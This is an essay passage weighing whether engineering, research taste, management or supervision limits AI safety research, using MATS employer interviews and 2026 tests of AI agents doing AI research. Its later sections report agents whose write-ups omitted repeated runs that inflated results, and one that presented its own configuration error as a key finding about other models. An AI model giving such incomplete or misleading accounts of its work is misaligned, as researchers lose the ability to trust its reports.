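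Engineering skill is a less sharp limit when some people can both design and program. The original team produces six designs a month that nobody builds, and if the designers could program, they could spend some of the time they put into those designs on building instead. Jones described something like this at Anthropic, where one of the "most pure researchers" had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different machines call each other.

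This treats every experiment as equally valuable. If only two of the team's ten designs each month are worth running, and it can't tell which two, completing four experiments gives it an average of 0.8 useful results a month, and completing six gives it 1.2.

Research taste is the ability to judge, before seeing the results, which experiments are worth the effort. A team with perfect taste would build the two good designs first and get two useful results a month without adding engineers. The table also includes a team with better ideas, where four in ten designs are good.

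| Useful results a month | Completes 4 experiments | Completes 6 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 good designs in 10, chosen at random | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 good designs in 10, always picked first | 2 | 2 |
| 4 good designs in 10, chosen at random | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 good designs in 10, always picked first | 4 | 4 |

For the team that chooses at random, the extra engineering adds 0.4 useful results a month, while perfect taste would add 1.2. Nobody has perfect taste, but a modest improvement would match the gain from the extra engineering. If 30% of the designs the team built were good, instead of 20%, its four experiments would produce an average of 1.2 useful results a month, up from 0.8, without the extra engineers.

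Engineering can also make up for a lack of taste. If the team could build, run and analyse all ten designs, it wouldn't have to choose between them and would get both useful results. So a team with poor taste has more reason to want engineers than a team with excellent taste, provided some of its ideas are good and it can recognise a useful result.

### Where systems engineering limits research

Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on both of Anthropic's large interpretability projects, similarly defended engineering in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *The Utility of Interpretability*, after a host suggested that research seemed a more valuable career. Ameisen replied that having the idea is often not the hardest part, and that being able to execute ideas quickly and get results is "really the 90% of the value". Very few people can hand an idea to an assistant and come back three months later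 for the answer. According to Ameisen, the most productive researchers find the shortest way to check an idea themselves, and much of that work is engineering.

That figure isn't meant literally, and Ameisen counts interpreting the experiment correctly as part of execution, which in the pipeline is analysis rather than building. The remark therefore supports hiring people who can do the whole cycle quickly more than hiring specialist engineers.

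Ameisen said that many of the bottlenecks in research on pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) and fine-tuning (the shorter training that follows) are "extremely good engineering and systems engineering". Researchers can often improve results more by adding computing power and data than by trying to think of a cleverer design, and adding them is largely an engineering job. Ameisen was speaking from experience, having worked on fine-tuning Anthropic's commercial models before moving to interpretability.

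Ameisen says interpretability needs less engineering because people can study small open models on a laptop. Ameisen's own team needed a lot of infrastructure, but once the team had built it, going from a prompt to a picture of what happened inside the model took minutes. Ameisen thought colleagues had finished a follow-up study of one jailbreak in a few days, and also said the field had plenty of ideas. If that's right, building infrastructure was the bottleneck in interpretability for a while, and the engineers largely removed it.

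### Is the field short of good questions?

Many critics of the claim that engineering skill limits progress in alignment research think the field hasn't found the right questions and won't find them by running more experiments. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

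Wentworth's explanation is mainly about selection. One imaginary newcomer spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and switches to technical governance. Another works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small but tangible results, and carries on with funders' support. If this happens across the field, most people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc rather than people who can improve PyTorch.

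On this view, more engineering could do harm, since it helps researchers get tangible results on easy problems with less effort. But Wentworth assumes that most researchers choose problems that are easy rather than important, and leaves the argument for that to other essays. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of the work Wentworth dismisses sensibly starts with problems that people can make progress on.

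Other critics object to the field's choice of problems and experiments but don't want more theory. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wishes that the typical safety researcher were much more ambitious and blames the incentives created by jobs and funding. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disagreed with him about ambition, answering that mechanistic interpretability, one of the more ambitious directions, had probably been bad for the field because the people doing it could have done something more useful.

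*PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026) lists only a few groups that work directly on how to align superintelligent AI, though it doesn't say that this is a mistake. Paul Christiano, whose theoretical programme is on the list, replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if research on existing systems counts. He expects many of the lessons from current models to remain important for more powerful ones. His reply carries some weight because he has bet on theory and could easily have dismissed the experimenters. He also thinks there's a real chance that the incremental methods will break down if AI improves very quickly.

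In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) is more confident in experiments, and expects alignment to progress as deep learning has, almost entirely by trying things, often with "dumb hacks". Yet Aschenbrenner also found very little research that addressed the core difficulties. Someone can consistently believe both that experiments will solve alignment and that the field is running the wrong ones.

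The disagreement depends a good deal on how many attempts people will get at making AI safe. In the discussion of *PSA*, several commenters argued that most sciences and technologies grew by trial and error, with theory coming later. Another pointed out that people could can food without germ theory, but might not have thought to boil the can on their first try. Running many experiments is very useful if researchers can make mistakes on weaker systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. If those lessons don't carry over and the first superintelligent system has to be safe, understanding matters more, and engineers can help only by running experiments that improve it.

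Nobody knows which of these worlds we are in. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Hubinger uses a graph by Chris Olah that ranks the possible difficulty of alignment from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. The progress claim is most plausible in the middle of that range, since Apollo took an enormous amount of engineering and a mathematical proof may take almost none. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* takes the opposite view in its title, but even it allows that alignment may turn out to be more of an engineering problem.

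Interpretability research partly tests whether engineering skill is the binding constraint. In 2024 Anthropic called superposition mainly an engineering challenge, and its interpretability team later got feature dictionaries to work on a commercial model. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that change as choosing problems more carefully and checking progress by experiment.

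These changes don't show that the engineering was wasted. Lindsey gives other reasons for Anthropic's change, including that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and that the company needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. But if a team changes its goal after removing its engineering bottleneck, engineering was probably not its only constraint.

### Computing power and access to models

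Some teams are limited by computing power or access to the right models before they run out of engineers. If the hypothetical team could pay for only two runs a month instead of eight, it would complete two experiments, however many it could build. Hiring a skilled engineer also wouldn't get a group outside the large companies permission to retrain Claude. One commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post said that researchers outside those companies often have limited access to the biggest models, especially for training.

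Engineers can stretch a fixed amount of computing, though. If they halve the computing each run needs, the team can do twice as many runs. The researcher who trained a million-feature dictionary on a single chip did something similar. Outside groups can also choose questions that suit small open models, as Ameisen recommended. The objection is therefore much stronger for research on how frontier models are trained than for research on open models.

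Institutions can also be a constraint. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the main obstacles to automating alignment research are structural and that removing them depends on building institutional capacity.

### Speeding up AI capabilities

Safety engineering uses many of the same skills as building more powerful AI. In a more recent advertisement for its interpretability team, Anthropic told applicants that training dictionaries of features "looks a lot like model pretraining". A tool that speeds up safety experiments may therefore speed up other research at the same company, and an engineer who joins the safety team can later move to another team. One commenter asked Jones why anyone should expect the work to reduce risk overall, given the argument that OpenAI had increased it.

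Halberstadt describes a less direct version of the argument, in which companies have to make a model behave well before they can release it, so work on aligning current models may just help them release sooner. The usual reply is that people are learning things from this work that could help with superintelligence, or at least make it possible to safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could.

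Halberstadt adds that refusing an alignment job won't slow a company down, because someone equally good who doesn't care about the risk will take it. That may be a fair answer to people who feel guilty about applying, but it's hard to reconcile with Jones's argument. If an equally good engineer is always available, one more applicant adds almost nothing to the amount of engineering done, and the case for applying depends on caring more about safety than whoever would otherwise be hired. Jones did ask for "aligned" engineering talent, though, which may be scarcer than engineering talent in general.

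This objection also applies to scientists, whose discoveries can make AI more capable. It is about whether a team's output does any good, not what limits that output.

### Engineering and ideas as complements

Engineering and ideas each make the other more valuable, so asking which matters more can be a bad question. In the table, a team choosing at random gains 0.4 useful results from the extra engineering and 0.8 from having twice as many good designs. Making both changes adds 1.6, more than the two gains combined.

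Engineering and research are also hard to separate. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, notes that designing benchmarks and other measures is closely tied to empirical alignment research and is often the hardest part of it. Someone building a test of a model's honesty has to decide what counts as honesty while writing the code. A lab that hired engineers to do the building for its scientists might also be giving those engineers some of the most difficult thinking.

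A team with money for one more person still has to choose, however, and where its work piles up can help it decide. A long list of experiments that nobody has had time to build suggests hiring an engineer, while a folder of results that nobody has read suggests hiring someone to analyse them. The list can overstate the need for an engineer, though, because untested ideas are easy to produce. Before hiring, the team could ask how many of those experiments any member would still want to run if each took a month of their own time.

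## Which skills do safety organisations say they lack?

Some of the best public evidence about the field as a whole comes from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. To help decide whom to train, MATS interviews employers about the people they need. It held 31 interviews in early 2024 and another 23 in late 2025. The answers are mainly evidence about whether safety teams struggle to find good engineers, but some also address whether an engineer is the most useful person a team could add.

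### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts for 30 minutes to two hours each. They began by examining a common claim in the field, that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders. They found it partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations, but even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight.

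They sorted people into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and create research agendas. Most can run experiments, but they choose them based on a worked-out view of how AI might go wrong. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing agenda, and use each result to pick the next experiment. Ethan Perez is the main example. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people, running projects and communicating.

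What employers wanted depended on their size.

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organisations usually exist because one Connector had an idea and wanted a team to pursue it, so they had little use for a second Connector. One interviewee said that another ideas person would need really good ideas, which many ideas people didn't have. Once organisations reached around 20 staff, they strongly needed managers. FAR.AI was at about this stage when it advertised for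 a head of engineering.

The last row of the table shows funders' preferences rather than employers'. Funders told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather see more proposals within a few promising directions than many speculative new agendas. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

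Research engineers don't have their own row or type here. Iterators have almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as fast and productive engineers, so the type includes many people a laboratory would call research engineers. It also includes scientists who code quickly. Most Iterators probably count as hybrids.

The clearest support for the hiring claim is the finding that nearly every role at the largest companies, whatever its title, required very strong software skills. Many developers would struggle to work in a codebase as big as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Good code also has lasting value, because it is easier to extend and almost everything these companies do runs on code they wrote themselves. Anthropic still applied this standard to researchers in a later advertisement for its interpretability team, where it said that every member writes code, designs and runs experiments,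 and interprets the results.

But a high standard for everyone is different from a shortage of specialist engineers. Machine learning engineers appear in the table only once, in second place. Employers mostly seemed to want people who could build and run their own experiments. That is closer to Ameisen's argument for doing the whole cycle quickly than to Jones's appeal for people who could fix a bug in PyTorch.

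The shortage of Iterators was also partly due to a mismatch between applicants and employers. Training programmes, including MATS, received many applications from aspiring Connectors, but few organisations wanted to hire Connectors without a strong record. A technically strong person from outside the field could become a useful Iterator, but might need six months or more of extra study. Connectors took much longer to train, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, preferably while debating with busy experts.

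### Managers and research engineers at Anthropic

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to parts of this in a comment under the report. The commenter didn't think large companies always needed Iterators most. The team considered managers its most important hires at the time, expected a lack of them to limit its growth, and was struggling to find them. It wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, liked managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. The commenter also thought research engineers mattered more than the report suggested, and said that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Claude 3 Sonnet project, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them.

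Anthropic's advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* describes a team with three subteams, all of which needed a mixture of engineering and research. The team's most important vacancy was for a manager rather than a scientist or an engineer. The manager would handle careers, performance and hiring, and work with a technical lead who had more responsibility for the direction of the research.

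One of the MATS authors replied that the two accounts didn't conflict. The author estimated that each manager lets a team take on 5 to 10 more Iterators. If the team couldn't have hired those people otherwise, the manager deserves credit for about half of their output, which makes one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. A company starting a safety team from scratch would need one or two Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators. It might need to hire fewer Amplifiers from outside, since many organisations promote managers from within.

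MATS and Anthropic disagree mostly because they were answering different questions. MATS wanted to know how many people of each type to train, and a team needs several Iterators for every manager. Anthropic was describing the vacancy that was holding it back. The report's ranking doesn't distinguish between how many people employers need and which vacancy is holding them back, since it records only that they prioritised one type over another.

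Another exchange under the report suggests that Anthropic wasn't unusual. A commenter asked whether adding more people to popular subjects such as interpretability would bring diminishing returns. The MATS author replied that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, and that each agenda could probably take on more than 100 Iterators if it weren't for a lack of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. If so, a shortage of managers limited hiring in 2024 more than a shortage of Iterators did.

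The author's answer about research engineers is less convincing. It describes a research engineer as more or less an Iterator with different technical requirements, and recommends running experiments that need a lot of home-made tools as preparation for the job. This description fits someone who writes the code for a prompting study. It is a worse fit for the people who split Anthropic's autoencoders across several chips or built its orchestrator, since somebody quick at small experiments might not manage such long builds. Counting both kinds of engineer as Iterators could hide a shortage of the second kind. The commenter's claim also needs a small qualification. The project clearly depended on difficult engineering, but about half of the interpretability team worked on both infrastructure and results, so it is hard to say how much depended on people with the title of research engineer.

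The shortage of managers seems to have eased. By January 2026, Anthropic was telling applicants that its interpretability team had no open posts for research managers but was still hiring research engineers and research scientists. The team may have hired managers or promoted some of its own staff. The MATS author had predicted that Anthropic would relax the job's requirements if the shortage got bad enough. A team needs only a few managers, so two or three good hires can end this kind of shortage, while the need for people who build and run experiments grows with the team.

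### The shortage of supervisors

By late 2025, employers were instead saying that technical organisations didn't have enough senior people to supervise the many talented junior researchers entering the field. Money often wasn't the obstacle, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality suffers. These findings come from MATS's second study, for which John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, with hiring managers, research leads and funders.

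Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. Once it has 12 juniors, it gains little from hiring another, however good, whereas another senior researcher would let it take on three more. If a third of the juniors can supervise others after three years, the organisation will have eight senior researchers and room for 24 juniors. But an employer that only hires people who already work independently isn't training future supervisors, so the shortage may last longer.

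Employers couldn't risk mistakes, so they looked for people who needed very little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a trusted colleague who had, and gave less weight to interviews, credentials and even publications. This must make the shortage look worse than it is, because a very good engineer from a software company may have nobody in AI safety to vouch for them. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on and supervise more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

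Teichman's interviewees thought research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They took it to include scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. It is also hard to observe, and three-month fellowships were often too short to show whether someone was independent or worked well only under close supervision. Some organisations therefore wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week ones, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many candidates.

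Employers still lacked people with certain engineering skills. They wanted people who could quickly learn to navigate a large codebase, coordinate with other teams, and write code suited to how long it had to last. Anthropic's interpretability team had needed the last of these skills when it decided how long to tolerate a slow shuffle. People tend to learn these skills on large shared projects, which a fellow working alone for three months doesn't get. Some interviewees wanted training programmes to give fellows a large shared codebase to work on.

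MATS found that frontier companies divided engineers and researchers most sharply, with separate roles for implementation and research. Implementation roles required senior software skills that usually come from years in industry. Companies filled many of these roles with their existing engineers, who already knew the systems, so outsiders had a better chance of getting a research role. But the division isn't complete. Google DeepMind told applicants in *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment team is hiring for applied interpretability research* to expect to spend about half their time on novel research and half on implementing existing methods.

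### Junior and senior engineers with AI tools

Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years. They were moving towards agents that could implement a whole feature unaided. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. The senior engineers noticed when the AI's code was poorly designed and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted whatever it produced and ended up with tangled code that somebody had to rewrite.

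If that's right, AI tools raise the standard for engineers while reducing how much code people write. They would also worsen the shortage of supervisors, since a junior engineer who produces bad code faster needs more supervision. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would want fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste and strategic judgement who could direct AI systems. These are employers' impressions of the tools of late 2025, which have improved a good deal since, and nobody in the study measured the difference between junior and senior engineers.

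For the same reason, a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025, but thought AI would take over more of the daily work of running experiments, leaving people to decide what to study. MATS suggested that training people to set agendas might already have a higher expected value for the field than training more people to work on existing ones.

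When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, MATS hadn't checked formally. Its impression was that the three types still made sense, but that companies increasingly wanted someone between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least an Iterator with extremely good taste. The 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs, so there was no clear forecast to check. The prediction about Connectors is plausible, but anyone planning a career around it is relying on guesses by people who were still hiring mostly Iterators.

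### Other surveys and counts of advertised jobs

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, published by 80,000 Hours in September 2025, is more encouraging to job-seekers. It concludes that people don't need a niche skill or more than ten years' experience, and that taking initiative and being willing to learn are often enough. This may be true even with a shortage of senior people, because managers with no time to supervise will value junior applicants who take initiative. 80,000 Hours also published the findings in a careers newsletter that encouraged readers to apply for jobs, while Teichman was looking for what stopped organisations from growing.

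Counting job advertisements avoids relying on what employers say in interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* puts the average number of AI-related roles on its job board at 63 a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%. Non-profit jobs were the most common for most of that time, which 80,000 Hours thinks may partly reflect whom it knows best. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* sorts three years of AI safety postings from the same board by the skills employers wanted. Research skills often appeared with another skill, such as software engineering, management or information security, which fits the demand for hybrids. Information security was very important at AI companies, although neither MATS study gives it much attention. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management combined with operations, strategy or policy,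 and cared much less about research and technical skills.

Even a perfect count wouldn't measure a shortage, because a post filled in a week counts as much as one that stays open for a year. The count also probably understates the demand for senior engineers, because companies fill many implementation roles internally and those jobs may never appear on the board.

Other sources also describe management skills as scarce, but less firmly than the MATS studies do. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* says management and operations are neglected because people find them less exciting than working on the problem directly. *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 investigation of operations and research management jobs, draws on eight interviews, mostly with field-building and governance organisations. Its interviewees described a lack of senior people with experience outside the field,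 but the head of one small research organisation said hiring for these jobs was not among its main challenges. The organisation had solved its latest problem by hiring someone through a referral.

Some experienced people also seem to want to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Presumably few of them could supervise an interpretability project straight away, so their interest doesn't disprove the shortage of senior researchers. But some might be able to manage one if a technical lead handled the science, as one does at Anthropic.

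There is no similar shortage of juniors. By one estimate from spring 2026, AI safety research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, and many of the fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. If each supervisor can take on three people, placing 2,000 graduates would require nearly 700 supervisors with no one else to supervise. MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but it prefers applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there", so this high rate is weak evidence of how the average fellow will do.

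### Vacancies and impact

Both MATS studies have the usual weaknesses of interviews. The 2024 interviewees were anonymous, and yams and colleagues present a distilled consensus without attributing views to anyone, so a reader can't tell whether three people or 23 held a given view, or whether they were funders or engineers. Teichman calls the later work a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS also interviewed different groups for the two studies, which could explain part of the change between 2024 and 2025.

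MATS isn't neutral either. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of building the field, and said he somewhat identified with the role. Anthropic's vacancy for a manager is some independent evidence of demand for Amplifiers, but much of what the field knows about its hiring needs comes from one organisation that trains people for these jobs.

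A deeper objection is that employers know which vacancies they have but not who would do most to make AI safe. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2024 report, one critic argued that employers' wishes are a good guide only if people already in the field know how to turn effort into progress. The critic thought that most experts, if asked, would have admitted that their alignment plans wouldn't work. In that case, the field may most need people with new approaches, whom existing teams have no reason to hire. Kidd replied that by "talent needs" MATS had meant the jobs and funding that existed, and that saying which ones ought to exist was beyond the report's scope. The critic accepted that reading, but newcomers who see the phrase in a title could easily think it means what ought to exist.

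The problem is worst for potential founders. One reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. yams and colleagues had deliberately said little about founders. Kidd told Haimes that researchers have a standard route, publishing a good paper and getting a reference from a leading researcher, but that founders have no clear path. About 10% of MATS's pre-2025 participants have founded AI safety organisations, according to MATS, but a survey of established employers would have shown almost no demand for founders.

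This bias probably affects the figures for Connectors much more than those for engineers. A new organisation starts with a founder's idea and then needs somebody to build its experiments. The small organisations in the 2024 study were in this position, and they wanted Iterators first and machine learning engineers second.

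## Does AI-written code make engineering skill less scarce?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. If a small organisation told MATS in 2024 that it wanted a machine learning engineer, an AI agent could have written much of that engineer's code two years later. Whether the organisation would still need the engineer depends on what engineers do besides write code.

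The laboratories' own accounts mostly describe time saved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that people increasingly use AI to write tests and check code too, which speeds up everyone who works on AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models doesn't mention this. Neither Clark nor OpenAI makes clear whether engineers or scientists gained more.

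AI-written code could make engineers less valuable or more valuable. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value, while complementary tasks it can't do tend to gain value. Writing a routine program to load data has probably lost value already. But engineers also decide what the program should do and notice when it silently drops half the data, and those skills might have gained value.

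### Sorting the work by task

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks at a frontier AI company and rates how far current AI automates each one. Epoch AI made its own list because the tasks in O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks, are too broad to describe AI research usefully. According to a glossary entry, Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the listed tasks fall into six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. On a team that keeps the roles apart, engineers usually lead the building and running, and scientists usually lead the deciding, designing and analysing.

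| Rating | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Looks things up, helps with brainstorming, polishes text | Nearly everything |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
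| 5 | Completes the task alone | Little or nothing |

People's work changes a lot on this scale before it disappears. At 2, an engineer still does most of the work, while at 4 the engineer mainly approves AI-written code, which requires telling good code from bad. A building task could therefore move from 2 to 4 without making expert engineers any less scarce.

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, and they date from June 2026, before the release of several stronger models. It also divided tasks that involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about them. An average for each category would therefore partly reflect how Epoch AI divided it. Experiments are a better way to compare building with choosing.

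### Tests on real research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested building and choosing together. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an AI agent, and asked researchers who wrote the original paper to grade the agent's paper as a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional credit for graphics chips. The agents also had web access, but they couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

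The agents did all the engineering the research needed, though the team had to patch a bug in the software that ran them. The agents carried out hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human graders later found, but listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats,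 and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol with different software failed in much the same ways. But two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for taking a side in the debate over whether AI will soon rapidly improve itself, which could have influenced how they ran the study.

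In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test with a clearer measure of success. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

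Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

Newer models had probably seen the human method during training, yet they still couldn't match its published result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. This complicates the finding that agents can do all the engineering, because an agent that can get hundreds of experiments to run may still fail to make a difficult method work as well as it did for its inventors.

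Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. While studying sycophancy, Lee had noticed how easily such a limit can change a result.

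*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

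AI helps a lot more when the task has a number to improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. No group worked without AI, so the total time AI saves could be much larger than this difference.

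### If research taste becomes the limit

People who accept all these results can still disagree about which skills will be scarce. One view is that research taste will replace engineering as the limiting factor. The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The test by Kirgis and colleagues is the best evidence that they were right, since the agents built everything they needed and failed mainly because of poor judgement.

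AI might shift the bottleneck from building experiments to analysing them. The invented team in the earlier pipeline example could build 4 experiments a month, run 8 and analyse 6, so it completed 4. If AI let it build 40, it would complete 6, the most it can analyse, and further improvements in coding would add nothing. Choosing better experiments would still make its results more useful.

But the new limit in this example is analysis, and if AI took over the analysis too, the limit would be computing power. Taste matters because the team uses it to decide how to divide analysis time and computing power among experiments. If both were plentiful, the team would have less need to choose. The case for taste is therefore strongest when each run needs a lot of computing power, as in training large models, and weaker for prompting studies.

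Kapoor and Narayanan make a related point using Amdahl's law. Under this law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose building takes six weeks of a ten-week project. If AI makes the building a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four weeks, so the team finishes about 2.5 times as fast.

### If expert engineers gain value

Another view is that expert engineers become more valuable as designers and reviewers. Suppose a team makes 20 changes to its code each month and one in 20 contains an error that would alter a result. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors prevents 0.8 a month. If AI lets the team make 100 changes a month with the same error rate, that reviewer prevents 4. But one error a month now gets through, up from one every five months, so the team would have good reason to look for a better reviewer.

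The best evidence for this view is the kind of mistake AI made in Epoch AI's tests. From the write-ups alone, a reader could have believed that Fable 5 had found a useful training method, or that Astra had discovered a weakness in other models. Finding the mistakes required checking the runs and the settings. MATS's interviewees reported that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than junior ones, which also fits this view.

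Designing code well could matter as much as reviewing it. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents wrote a single script to reproduce all their results, but left a sprawling set of folders instead of clear, reusable components. This is common in academic research and may not matter for one paper, but it would matter a great deal to a team like Anthropic's interpretability group, whose members depend on the same code for years.

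AI can review code too, and Clark says it increasingly does. Safety teams have a special reason to be cautious about this, because they can't assume that an AI reviewer behaves as intended when that is the kind of thing they are trying to find out. Even so, a human expert may end up checking only a sample of the changes, or only those that affect a result. METR's pilot also doesn't show that experts gain most from better models, which could just as easily narrow the gap between great engineers and average ones.

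### If AI takes over both roles

AI may also automate scientists' work soon after engineers' work. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which took more than routine execution. OpenAI reports on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. These results are a reason to doubt that coming up with ideas will protect scientists' work from automation.

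The usual explanation is that a mathematician or a computer can check a proof, so AI can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. No program can certify that a safety experiment addresses the right question. Mathematicians had also already decided that these famous problems were worth solving. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can have original ideas about a well-defined problem, but weaker evidence that it can choose which problem to work on. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research papers, also has scientists propose the research direction before an agent does the experiments and the writing.

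This protection may not last. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the human graders agreed with many of its criticisms. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, companies could use the reviewer's scores to train AI to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't tell whether their reviewer was accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

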